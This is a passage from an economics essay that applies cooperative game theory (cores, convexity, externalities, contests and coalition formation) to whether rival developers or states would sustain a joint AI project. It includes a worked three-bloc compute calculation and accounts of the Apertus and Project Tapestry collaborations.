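| Group in whichever way hurts the leaver most | Contains 7.5, 8 and 8.5 | Contains equal shares |

Members are less likely to leave a coalition if they are pessimistic about how the others would respond. Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2021) note in *On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities* that any plausible core lies between the core for the most optimistic leavers and the core for the most pessimistic.

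Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) propose in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* that a party unsure how the others would respond if it left can assign probabilities to their possible responses. In the example with positive externalities, a party that believes the others would stay together with probability p expects to get 1 + 8p by leaving. The three parties' demands add up to no more than 24 if p is at most 7/8, so the core is empty only if the parties are very confident that the others would carry on without them. For games with equal parties and positive externalities, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that equal shares are stable if the parties' confidence that the others would stay together is low enough and falls sufficiently as the number of parties grows. They justify the second condition by arguing that large groups are hard to coordinate. The beliefs need not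 be correct, so a project could survive because its members underestimate how well the others would do without them.

In *The Core of a Partition Function Game*, Kóczy predicts how the remaining parties will respond instead of guessing. They play a smaller game among themselves, and the parties that leave expect an outcome in the core of that game. This is more demanding, since each coalition has to work out how every possible group of outsiders would settle, but it rules out threats that the outsiders would not want to carry out.

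### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose three equal parties compete for a prize of 1, such as a market that will not grow. Each has one unit of compute, and a bloc's share of the prize is proportional to its compute to the power r. A bloc of s members therefore receives

s^r / Σ sₖ^r,

where the sum runs over all the blocs. The exponent r measures how strongly compute affects who wins. If all three join, they receive the whole prize without a contest. A pair receives 2^r/(2^r + 1), and the party it leaves out receives the rest.

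| r | A pair receives | The party left out receives | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | Equal shares if a leaver expects the others to fall apart; otherwise empty |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Equal shares only |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Empty |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Empty |

By the Bondareva–Shapley condition for three parties, the core is non-empty only if the three pairs' winnings add up to at most 2. Each pair wins 2^r/(2^r + 1), which must therefore be at most 2/3, so r must be at most 1. When r is higher, the core is empty whatever a pair believes about outsiders, because the only outsider is a single party, which can neither split nor merge.

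Adding more parties does not help. When r is above 1, any majority wins more than its proportional share, even if everyone else unites against it. If the others each act alone, any bloc of two or more parties also wins more than its proportional share.

Increasing returns therefore have opposite effects on production and on contests. If a bloc with s units of compute produced s² of new value, three parties with one unit each would add 1, 3 and 5 as they joined, and the game would be convex. In a contest with r = 2, they add 0.33, 0.47 and 0.20 of the prize, so the game is not convex. The third party adds less than the second because it brings only the part of the prize that the other two would not have won without it.

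The threshold is also the same in both cases. A game of pooled training compute is convex if doubling the time horizon multiplies value by at least 4.6, and r is above 1 if doubling a bloc's horizon relative to its rival's multiplies the ratio of their winnings by more than 4.6.

When r is below 1, merging projects weakens a coalition. At r = 0.5, two parties win 0.59 with one joint entry but would win 0.67 with two separate ones. If a lone leaver expects the other two to stay merged, the core is empty, because the leaver would get 0.41. But a coalition can also keep separate entries and share the winnings. If the other two do that, the leaver gets only 0.33, and equal shares are stable.

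Most AI projects would both create value and take some of it from rivals. Suppose that a fraction w of the grand coalition's total worth of 1 is a contested prize, and the rest is ordinary output that rises with the square of compute. With r = 2, a pair can then make

0.8w + 0.44(1 − w),

which is at most 2/3 if w is at most about 0.62. A joint project with strongly increasing returns can thus be stable even if more than half of its value comes at others' expense.

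### When rivalry destroys part of the prize

A contest can also waste some of the prize, for example through price wars or accidents caused by haste. Let d be the fraction lost whenever more than one bloc competes. A pair then receives (1 − d) · 2^r/(2^r + 1), and the core is non-empty when

d ≥ 1/3 − (2/3) · 2^(−r).

At r = 2, unity is stable if rivalry destroys at least a sixth of the prize, and at r = 3 the threshold is a quarter. If rivalry destroys at least a third, unity is stable for every r, because even a pair certain to win would receive no more than the two thirds it would get from an equal division.

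In recent models of AI races, such losses come mainly from a disaster that harms everyone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

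If both firms race side by side, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. Racing forever is worse for both when the effective hazard, meaning the constant rate of disaster that would make racing equally bad, is above

(1 − g)(α − β).

The two firms do not always do what is best for both. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, because two racing firms would each have reason to slow down. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, so the firms may race even though pacing would be better for both. A merger or a binding agreement creates value in this middle range by ruling out the worse outcome. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, because a firm can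 then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume, based on surveys of experts, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If we put that risk into the contest with r = 2, and assume that the grand coalition avoids it, a pair expects 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the prize, barely more than its two-thirds share of a joint project. If each party's loss from a catastrophe, beyond the prize itself, were more than about 4% of the prize, no pair would gain by leaving. If that additional loss were above 61%, the grand coalition would be stable for every r.

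The danger can hold the parties together only if they believe in it. Roussel and colleagues find that two evenly matched states both race if they fear a rival's first-mover advantage more than they fear losing control. When the perceived danger of losing control is higher, it can be stable for both states to pause or for both to race, and the outcome depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived danger has been rising, citing expert statements and opinion polls.

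Outsiders can also destroy part of the prize deliberately. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. This is the case in which those left behind do as much damage as they can. At r = 2, a party that could credibly threaten to destroy a sixth of a breakaway pair's winnings would remove the pair's reason to leave. But the party may not want to carry out the threat once the pair has left, especially if the pair can retaliate.

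### Convexity with externalities

The usual inequality for a convex game has to specify how outsiders are grouped. Hafalir (2007), in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities*, proposed a version that makes the grand coalition the most efficient arrangement and guarantees that a suitably defined core is non-empty. Let P be the grouping of the parties outside both S and T. The condition is

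V(S; P, T\S) + V(T; P, S\T) ≤ V(S∪T; P) + V(S∩T; P, S\T, T\S),

where T\S means the members of T who are not in S, working as one coalition. Each term lists a coalition and then the groups it faces.

In the three-party contest, taking S as A and B and T as A and C gives

V(AB; C) + V(AC; B) ≤ V(ABC) + V(A; B, C).

The right-hand side is 1 + 1/3, so convexity requires that a pair win at most 2/3, which means r can be at most 1. But if S is A alone and T is B alone, the condition requires a pair to win at least the 2/3 that its two members would win in total separately. The contest is therefore convex only when r is exactly 1. If rivalry destroys part of the prize, the game can be convex for a wider range of r. At r = 2, it is convex if rivalry destroys at least 21% of the prize, compared with the 17% needed for a non-empty core. If rivalry destroys 40%, the game is convex for every r of 1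 or more.

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also compares coalitions that face different arrangements of outsiders. A game is convex in their sense if a newcomer's contribution never falls as the coalition grows or the outsiders become more divided. The benefit a coalition gets when a group of outsiders splits in two must also never fall under either change. The core is then non-empty even if every leaver expects the outsiders to split into single players, which is the best case for a leaver in these games.

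One example from Alonso-Meijide and colleagues shows mild rivalry. Three parties make 15 together and any pair makes 10. A lone party makes 5 if the other two work separately and 4 if they unite. The game is convex in the researchers' sense because the pair does not gain at the lone party's expense. Rivalry is compatible with this kind of convexity when the pairs' gains are small enough. The researchers also prove that such convexity is impossible if any coalition benefits when outsiders merge, as can happen with spillovers.

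### When outsiders can copy the joint project

If outsiders can cheaply copy what a joint project develops, staying out may be more attractive than joining. Economists have studied this problem most in climate agreements, because every country benefits when others cut emissions. Without additional incentives, typically only two or three countries join, a basic result that *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) traces to work by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993 and Scott Barrett in 1994.

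A small model shows where such a low number comes from and how it changes when copying is imperfect. Each of n parties chooses an amount of research q, at a cost of q²/2. A unit of research is worth 1 to every member of the project that produces it and σ to every other party, so σ measures how well outsiders can copy. A party working alone does one unit. In a project with s members, a unit benefits all s, so each member does s units and the project produces s² in total.

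A member gets s² from the project and pays s²/2, leaving s²/2. If it leaves and the others carry on, it makes 1/2 from its own research and can copy the work of the remaining project, which is worth σ(s − 1)². What it gets from other outsiders is the same in both cases. Staying therefore pays if

s²/2 ≥ 1/2 + σ(s − 1)².

When σ is at most 1/2, this holds for a project of any size. When σ is higher, it holds only if

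s ≤ (2σ + 1)/(2σ − 1).

| Share of the value that outsiders can copy (σ) | Largest project that no member wants to leave |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Any size |
| 0.6 | 11 members |
| 0.75 | 5 members |
| 0.9 | 3 members |
| 1 | 3 members |

With perfect copying and ten parties, full cooperation is worth 50 to each. A party that leaves gets 81.5 if the other nine continue, because it benefits from nearly all the research and does very little of it. If the others stop cooperating too, it gets 9.5. In the stable arrangement with three members, each member gets 11.5 and each outsider 15.5. Everyone would be far better off in the grand coalition, but each party would do better still by staying out while the others cooperate.

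The earlier comparison of free models with the best closed ones gives a rough estimate of σ for AI. If a model's value is proportional to its time horizon, σ was as high as 0.67 when horizons doubled every seven months, and a joint project could then have at most six members before one preferred to leave. At the recent, faster pace, σ is below 0.5, so free riding no longer limits the project's size. For tasks that older models already do well, σ is much closer to 1, and few would join a project aimed at those tasks.

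Copying also becomes less useful as an outsider catches up. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two rival powers to pause frontier AI. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests. An outsider could therefore copy from a joint project for years without being able to overtake it that way. The agreement becomes harder to keep over time because, as compute grows, a country that secretly resumes development needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other has less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last until month 18.9.

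The parties could deter free riding by making the project conditional on everyone's membership. Cartels face a similar problem, because a firm that leaves benefits from the high prices the others maintain. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) finds that a cartel of all firms can be stable, whatever their number, if each firm expects the cartel to dissolve completely when one leaves. If firms expect the others to carry on, the cartel is stable only under narrow conditions, such as a small number of firms or large differences in their costs.

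Such a threat is hard to believe. In the model with ten parties and perfect copying, the nine who remain get 41.5 each if they continue and 9.5 if they disband. Chander answers that farsighted parties might disband anyway if they expected this to bring the leaver back and restore the grand coalition. For equal parties in games like this one, he proves that equal shares of the grand coalition's worth are stable when all parties are farsighted. The argument fits a treaty that can be suspended and renewed better than an AI project, whose members would lose staff and months of progress while it was disbanded.

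Payments can help when the parties differ. A coalition can satisfy all its members if its worth covers the sum of what each would get by leaving. *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules* (Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi, 2012) gives rules that stabilise the coalition with the highest total welfare among those that could be stable. In the example with equal parties, payments make no difference, because a larger share for one member must come from another that is equally tempted to leave.

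Spillovers also affect how much partners invest in research. In Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's 1988 two-firm model, firms that coordinate their research but still compete for customers invest more than independent rivals only if over half of each firm's cost savings leak to the other. With smaller leaks, each firm's research mainly hurts its partner's sales, so firms that coordinate do less of it. Developers that shared a research programme but sold competing products might therefore slow their research down.

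### Which blocs form instead

An empty core shows that the grand coalition is unstable but not what replaces it. Francis Bloch took up this question in *Endogenous structures of association in oligopolies* (1995). In his model, firms form associations that lower their members' costs, and then all the firms compete in the same market. This resembles developers that share a base model and sell rival products. The cost of producing one unit falls by a fixed amount for every member of a firm's association. If demand is linear and firms compete by choosing quantities, the output of a firm in an association of a members, and with it the firm's profit, rises with

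(n + 1)a − Σ aₖ²,

where n is the number of firms and the sum runs over the sizes of all the associations. The first term is the benefit of lower costs to the firm itself. The second reflects the lower costs of all the firms, including its own partners, which push the price down.

If everyone outside the association forms a second one, the expression becomes (n + 1)a − a² − (n − a)². It is highest when a is (3n + 1)/4, or about three quarters of the industry. With eight firms, six form one association and two form the other. Admitting a seventh firm would lower the six members' costs slightly, but it would lower the new member's costs much more and make it a stronger competitor. The six therefore will not admit the other two firms, which would like to join.

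Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra studied binding agreements in *A theory of endogenous coalition structures* (1999). In their model, the parties make proposals in turn, and a coalition cannot change once it forms. If the parties are equal, the first bloc to form chooses the size that gives each of its members the most, given how the remaining parties will group themselves.

In the contest with r = 2, a member of a bloc of s parties that faces a single rival bloc receives

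s / [s² + (n − s)²].

This is highest when s is n/√2, or about 71% of the parties. With ten parties, seven would form one bloc, and the other three would form another because they do better together than apart. Each member of the larger bloc would receive 12% of the prize and each member of the smaller one 5%, compared with 10% each if all ten joined together. Although the contest and Bloch's market work differently, both lead to a dominant bloc and one smaller rival when the parties are equal.

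Without binding agreements, there may be no stable arrangement. In the three-party contest with r = 2, the excluded party can always lure a member away from the pair with a better offer, as in the earlier game with an empty core. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) gives an example with the same circular pattern, in which each possible pair breaks up because one member and the outsider would both rather work together.

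Research on military alliances adds the problem of dividing the spoils. Stergios Skaperdas (1998), in *On the formation of alliances in conflict and contests*, found that alliances among three parties depend on whether two allies' chance of winning together exceeds the sum of their separate chances. In the contest above, this requires r to be above 1. But if allies cannot commit to a division in advance, they may fight over the prize after they win. At r = 2, if this second fight would destroy more than a sixth of the prize, each ally would expect less than the third it could expect with no alliance. States that doubt each other's promises may therefore remain separate even when increasing returns favour a joint project.

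### Evidence from rival standards

Technical standards provide some of the best evidence on how firms form rival blocs. As in AI, companies may want a common technology and still want to outsell one another. In *Standards Coalitions Formation and Market Structure in Network Industries*, Economides and Skrzypacz (2002) model firms that first join a standards coalition and then compete. In *Alliance Formation in Standard Setting*, Coenen and Gröndahl (2006) use the core to find when such coalitions are stable.

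In *Coalition Formation in Standard-setting Alliances* (1995), Robert Axelrod and four co-authors tested a simpler theory on nine computer companies that had to choose in 1988 between two versions of the Unix operating system. AT&T and Sun backed one through what became Unix International, while IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard were among those backing the other through the Open Software Foundation. The theory assumes that a company prefers a large alliance but dislikes sharing it with rivals, especially close ones that sell similar products to similar customers. It predicts that the companies will settle into an arrangement in which no single company would rather switch sides.

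Nine companies can divide between two alliances in 256 ways, counting the case in which all choose the same one. The theory predicted two of these divisions, and one of them placed most of the companies on the correct side. This is a good result for such a simple model, but it is only one case, and the theory gave no way to know in advance which prediction would be more accurate. It also covered only moves by single companies, whereas the core requires that no group would gain by moving.

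The result suggests that AI developers with similar products would tend to join different blocs, even if together they would have the most compute. The companies in the Unix case split because some were reluctant to strengthen their closest competitors. If companies cared only about an alliance's size, they would all join the same one.

Such divisions can last. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, point out that economic theory often predicts that one standard will take over, yet incompatible ones have persisted in railway gauges, modems, operating systems and instant messaging. Van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, describes similar fragmentation in information technology, where some standards groups cooperate and others compete. Frontier AI differs in that few companies could afford to take part in two projects, whereas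 they can usually support two standards at modest cost.

Formal work on AI races has focused on two players, which leaves out the choice of allies. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, Roussel and colleagues model two states, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race between the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues justify the simplification by citing the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. That may be reasonable for predicting who will lead, but a two-player model cannot show whether two parties would do better by excluding a third.

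Role-playing exercises allow more variety. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports races between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. The type of race affects how much of the prize is contested. Companies that sell to different customers can all gain from a better shared model, whereas a military advantage for one state is largely a loss for its rivals. The contest calculation therefore implies that a joint project among commercial developers could hold together at a level of increasing returns that would split an alliance of rival states.

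## A worked calculation for three blocs

Suppose the United States, China and the rest of the world each count as one party. Each can train an AI model alone or join the others. By the earlier formula for members who pool their chips and share one model, a coalition S is worth

v(S) = M(S) · C(S)^κ,

where M(S) is its members' total use of AI, C(S) their total compute, and κ the elasticity of the value of each use in compute. If M and C are shares of world totals, all three together are worth exactly 1, and every other worth is a fraction of the joint project's. The calculation starts with κ = 0.15, close to the Chinchilla exponent.

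### Shares of compute and use

The newest compute shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data. About 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% between 2022 and 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips, but they were slower on average.

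Nobody publishes a comparable measure of how much each bloc uses AI, so the calculation uses shares of world output instead. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts, lists output of $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China.

| | Share of compute | Share of output | Output share divided by compute share |
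|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 25.5% | 0.35 |
| China | 10% | 16.8% | 1.7 |
| Rest of the world | 18% | 57.7% | 3.2 |

The United States has many chips for its share of use, and the rest of the world has few.

### The seven worths

For the United States alone, the formula gives 0.255 × 0.72^0.15 = 0.243. The other worths follow in the same way. The last column shows how much a coalition gains over its members' separate projects.

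| Coalition | M | C | Worth | Gain from merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.255 | 0.72 | 0.243 | – |
| China | 0.168 | 0.10 | 0.119 | – |
| Rest | 0.577 | 0.18 | 0.446 | – |
| United States and China | 0.423 | 0.82 | 0.411 | 0.049 |
| United States and rest | 0.832 | 0.90 | 0.819 | 0.130 |
| China and rest | 0.745 | 0.28 | 0.616 | 0.050 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.192 |

The United States and the rest of the world can secure about two thirds of the total gain without China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed a compute coalition of democracies that resembles this pair, though it would include only part of the rest of the world.

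The three separate projects are together worth 0.808, so full cooperation adds 24%. If everyone used a model trained on American chips alone, the total would be 0.72^0.15 = 0.952. Access to a better model therefore accounts for three quarters of the gain, and adding the other blocs' chips accounts for the rest. People in many countries already get some of this access by buying American AI services. The formula leaves out this trade, so it overstates what a new joint project would add.

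### Convexity and the core

Every merger creates value, so the game is superadditive and the three-party test for convexity applies. The test requires that the first figure in each row not exceed the second.

| Party | Its two pairs | Grand coalition plus the party alone | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.230 | 1.243 | 0.013 |
| China | 1.026 | 1.119 | 0.093 |
| Rest | 1.434 | 1.446 | 0.012 |

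The game passes all three tests, but two of them only narrowly, as China's contribution illustrates. When China joins only the rest of the world, Chinese users get 0.139 from the joint model, and Chinese chips improve the model for the others by 0.031. When the United States is already a member, Chinese users get 0.168, because the model is better, but Chinese chips add only 0.013 for the others, because they partly duplicate the work of American chips. The gain to Chinese users slightly exceeds this loss, so China's total contribution rises from 0.169 to 0.181.

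Since the game is convex, the Shapley value is in the core. The table compares the Shapley value with two other divisions. The first is the marginal-product rule, which here divides 87% of the worth by use and 13% by compute. In the second, all three blocs use the joint model and nobody pays anyone.

| | Alone | Most it can receive in the core | Shapley value | Marginal-product rule | No payments |
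|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.243 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.255 |
| China | 0.119 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.168 |
| Rest | 0.446 | 0.589 | 0.524 | 0.525 | 0.577 |

Under the Shapley value, the United States and the rest of the world together receive 0.844, compared with the 0.819 they could make without China. The other two pairs have even less reason to leave, since each receives about 0.065 more than it could make on its own.

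All three divisions are in the core, including the one without payments. But without payments, the United States would gain only 0.012 by joining, about 5% of what it has alone. Under the Shapley value, the rest of the world pays the United States 0.053 and China pays it 0.012, in effect for the use of its chips.

### How much depends on the compute figures

With an older estimate of computing shares, the game is no longer convex. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted large computing clusters by location and put the United States at about 75% of their performance and China at 15%, which leaves 10% for the rest of the world. With these shares, China adds 0.197 to the rest of the world alone but only 0.188 once the United States has joined. The rest of the world has so few chips that whichever bloc joins it first greatly improves its model.

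Other figures give results between these two or close to them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American compute at roughly 16 times China's, more than twice the ratio in Epoch AI's data. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have around 15% of compute in 2031, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%. The table holds output shares and κ fixed and shows the smallest of the three margins, which is negative if the game is not convex.

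| Compute figures | United States | China | Rest | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | −0.009 |
| Compute supplied since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 0.012 |
| First half of 2026, assuming 10% for China | 78% | 10% | 12% | 0.007 |
| United States at 72%, China at a sixteenth of that | 72% | 4.5% | 23.5% | 0.010 |
| Forecast for 2031 | 69% | 15% | 16% | 0.001 |

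Each margin is at most about 1% of the joint project's value. If the United States keeps 72% of the compute and some of it moves from the rest of the world to China, the game stops being convex when China's share passes about 14%.

The data cannot rule out an error of that size. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The estimate includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and its author is confident only to within an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Rented chips are also hard to assign to a bloc, since a chip that trains a Chinese model in Malaysia is used by China but located in the rest of the world. According to Tom's Hardware's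 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, data centres elsewhere in Asia have long rented capacity to Chinese developers, and the United States recently tightened its rules on this.

Stability is much less sensitive to these errors than convexity is. The Shapley value is in the core in every row of the table. With the 2025 cluster shares, it gives the United States 0.329, China 0.166 and the rest of the world 0.505, all within 0.02 of the figures above.

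### A larger elasticity

At κ = 0.15, the United States would lose only 10% of its worth if it had half as many chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and fall behind less than one might expect. But if the value of a use rises with a model's time horizon, the estimate for κ is 0.454, and halving the chips reduces worth by 27%. With κ = 1, value per use is proportional to compute, which might be closer to the truth if a larger project also finds much better algorithms.

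| κ | Three separate projects | Smallest margin for convexity | Shapley value: United States | China | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.012 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.454 | 0.54 | 0.040 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.088 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

A larger κ makes the game more securely convex, because a newcomer's users gain more from joining a coalition that already has many chips. Even with the 2025 cluster shares, the game is convex once κ passes about 0.26. A larger κ also moves value towards the owner of the chips. The United States gets a third of the total at κ = 0.15 and almost half at κ = 1, while the rest of the world, whose main contribution is its users, gets less.

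### A cost for each added member

The worths so far leave out the cost of cooperating. Suppose each member after the first adds a cost k, through security, duplicate facilities and slower decisions, for example. A project of two then costs k more, and a project of three costs 2k more. Parties that would lose by merging can stay apart.

The full project is worth 1 − 2k, and three separate projects are worth 0.808 in total. These values are equal at k = 0.096, so cooperation among all three blocs loses its advantage over complete separation when each added member reduces the project's value by nearly 10% of its gross worth.

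The grand coalition breaks down well before that. China makes 0.119 alone and adds 0.181 to the other two, a net gain of only 0.062. Once k is higher than this, the United States and the rest of the world do better without China, and no division can keep all three together. Their own partnership survives until k reaches 0.130, which is all that the two gain by merging. When k is between 0.062 and 0.130, the best arrangement is therefore a joint project without China. China is left out because it has the smallest shares of both use and compute, so it adds the least, and the result doesn't depend on any hostility between the blocs.

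The cost does not change the convexity tests as long as it is below 0.049, because it appears equally often on both sides of each inequality. The game stays convex up to 0.062, although the United States and China would no longer merge as a pair. The cost of admitting a member does not rise with the size of the group here, unlike in the fixed-cost example, where there is a cost between each pair of members.

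At κ = 0.454, the project would still be worthwhile at much higher costs. China would remain worth including for k up to 0.148, and the full project would be worth more than three separate ones for k up to 0.228.

### A prize for the most compute

Some of the value of AI may go to whichever bloc is ahead. Suppose the bloc with the most compute wins an extra prize p, in the same units as the other worths. The United States has 72% of compute, so it would still have the most even if China and the rest of the world united. Every coalition that includes the United States is therefore worth p more, and the other coalitions are worth the same as before.

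The prize adds the same amount to each American contribution, so it leaves the convexity margins unchanged and only raises the American share by p in every core division and in the Shapley value. If p is 0.2, the Shapley value gives the United States 0.520, China 0.156 and the rest of the world 0.524, out of a total of 1.2. Unlike the pairs in the earlier contest among three equal parties, China and the rest of the world cannot win the prize by excluding the United States.

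That protection disappears if no party has a majority. Suppose the United States had 45% of compute, China 25% and the rest of the world 30%, with output shares as before. Any pair would then beat the remaining party. Without the prize, the three pairs are worth 1.88 in total, within the limit of 2 for a non-empty core. The prize adds 3p to the pairs' total but only 2p to the limit, so the core is empty once p is above about 0.12. A majority owner of compute can therefore make a joint project more stable, though on terms that favour the owner.

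### Firms own the chips

The calculation treats each bloc as if its government could decide how to use all the chips in its territory. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also notes that most frontier developers run their models on chips that belong to someone else, and that much of the world's compute serves other purposes.

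No American developer has close to a majority of the world's advanced compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share at only about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10% and that of China's DeepSeek at barely 1%. It argues that what matters for AI progress is how much compute a country concentrates in one project. If every bloc used the same fraction of its chips, all seven worths would shrink in proportion and the results on convexity and shares would stand. But the fractions may differ. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts two thirds of its compute into a single national effort. If it did so while the United States and the rest of the world each used a fifth of theirs, the effective shares would be 58% for the United States, 27% for China and 15% for the rest of the world. The game would fail one convexity test by 0.014, so it would not be convex, but the Shapley value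 would still be in the core.

### Value that no one can transfer

The division without payments shows that the basic project could survive even if the parties could not transfer value, but it would be fragile. If joining caused the United States losses of more than 0.012, for example because its technical secrets leaked, it would do better alone unless the others compensated it. China and the rest of the world gain more from access to the joint model, so they could bear losses of up to 0.049 and 0.131 respectively.

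The problem is harder if the prize is military superiority, because the United States cannot keep its lead and also give China an equally good model, and money may be a poor substitute for that lead. Even if the other two blocs gave up everything they gained from American membership, the United States would receive only 0.142 more than it makes alone without the prize. A government that valued its lead at more than 0.142 would refuse to join.

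### Output as a measure of use

Output is a poor measure of how much AI each bloc uses, because a factory and a software company may produce the same value but use very different amounts of AI. Revenue is flawed too, because it leaves out free use. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, but 80,000 Hours points out that most Chinese companies release their best models for free. Low revenue doesn't mean that few people in China use AI. The American companies' revenue also includes foreign sales, so it doesn't measure American use.

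Exchange rates also affect the result. At market rates, the United States has about a quarter of world output. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $222.8 trillion after adjusting for what money buys in each country, and this lowers the American share to about 15%. If use is 15% in the United States, 20% in China and 65% elsewhere, the game is still convex at κ = 0.15, but the Shapley value for the United States falls from 0.320 to 0.227 and China's rises from 0.156 to 0.184. If each bloc's use were instead proportional to its compute, the game would be convex for any positive κ, as it was for equal members.

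Treating the rest of the world as one party also overstates its bargaining position. If it consisted of ten equal countries that trained their models separately, their combined worth would be 0.316 instead of 0.446. They would have a weaker alternative to joining either the United States or China, and each could try to reach its own agreement before the others did. The "middle powers" club that the European Council on Foreign Relations proposed could be worth forming even if its members expected to join a larger project later, because together they could more easily refuse a poor offer.

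## Joint AI projects and rival developers so far

The United States, China and the rest of the world have no joint AI project, and neither do the leading developers. Smaller groups pool chips, data or researchers, but so far they work well below the frontier.

### Projects that pool inputs

Apertus, a Swiss language model, is one of the few finished joint AI projects. Two technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, provided most of the researchers, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre granted the computing time. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the larger version took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours, on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 chips in one supercomputer. Meta had used about six times as much compute for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. If the compute used in leading training runs kept growing 4.1-fold a year, a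 frontier run in September 2025, when Apertus came out, took nearly 30 times as much as Apertus. With identical algorithms and κ = 0.454, the frontier model's time horizon would be about 4.5 times as long as that of Apertus.

Apertus did well on multilingual tests for an open model of its size. Its training text covers 1,811 languages and excludes websites whose owners had opted out. Anyone may copy and modify the model, so outsiders benefit as much as members do. In the earlier model of voluntary research, a project can have at most three members if outsiders can copy its results perfectly. Apertus doesn't test that limit, because public institutions in one country paid for its training.

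Serving Apertus was more international. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) lists Amazon Web Services, AI Singapore and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure among the partners that supplied chips. For the first month, they and others provided over 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries, equivalent to about 160 chips running continuously, or 2% of the GPU-hours used in training. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility*, free access depends on donated chips and advertising subsidies, and the organisation hopes to add paid tiers and contributions from states. A donor that withdrew could still run Apertus on its own chips, so donors' participation depends more on goodwill than on shared gains.

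Project Tapestry aims to make training itself international. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, announced it in April 2026. The participants include India's national model programme BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York, and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. Each partner trains a copy of a shared base model on its own data and sends back only the changed weights. Partners can also build their own versions, which they own outright.

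The first results came in September, from two trials at four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports that halving the number of times the sites merged their weights, with total training held constant, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Local training continued when a partner lost its connection. Training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

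The trials show that the method works across institutions, but they are too small to measure the value of pooling. They also suggest a problem for larger runs, because a partner with much more compute than the others gains little from them. Similarly, in the three-bloc calculation, the United States gained only 0.012 from joining without payments. Tapestry plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to begin a frontier-scale effort in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find enough compute, data and capital.

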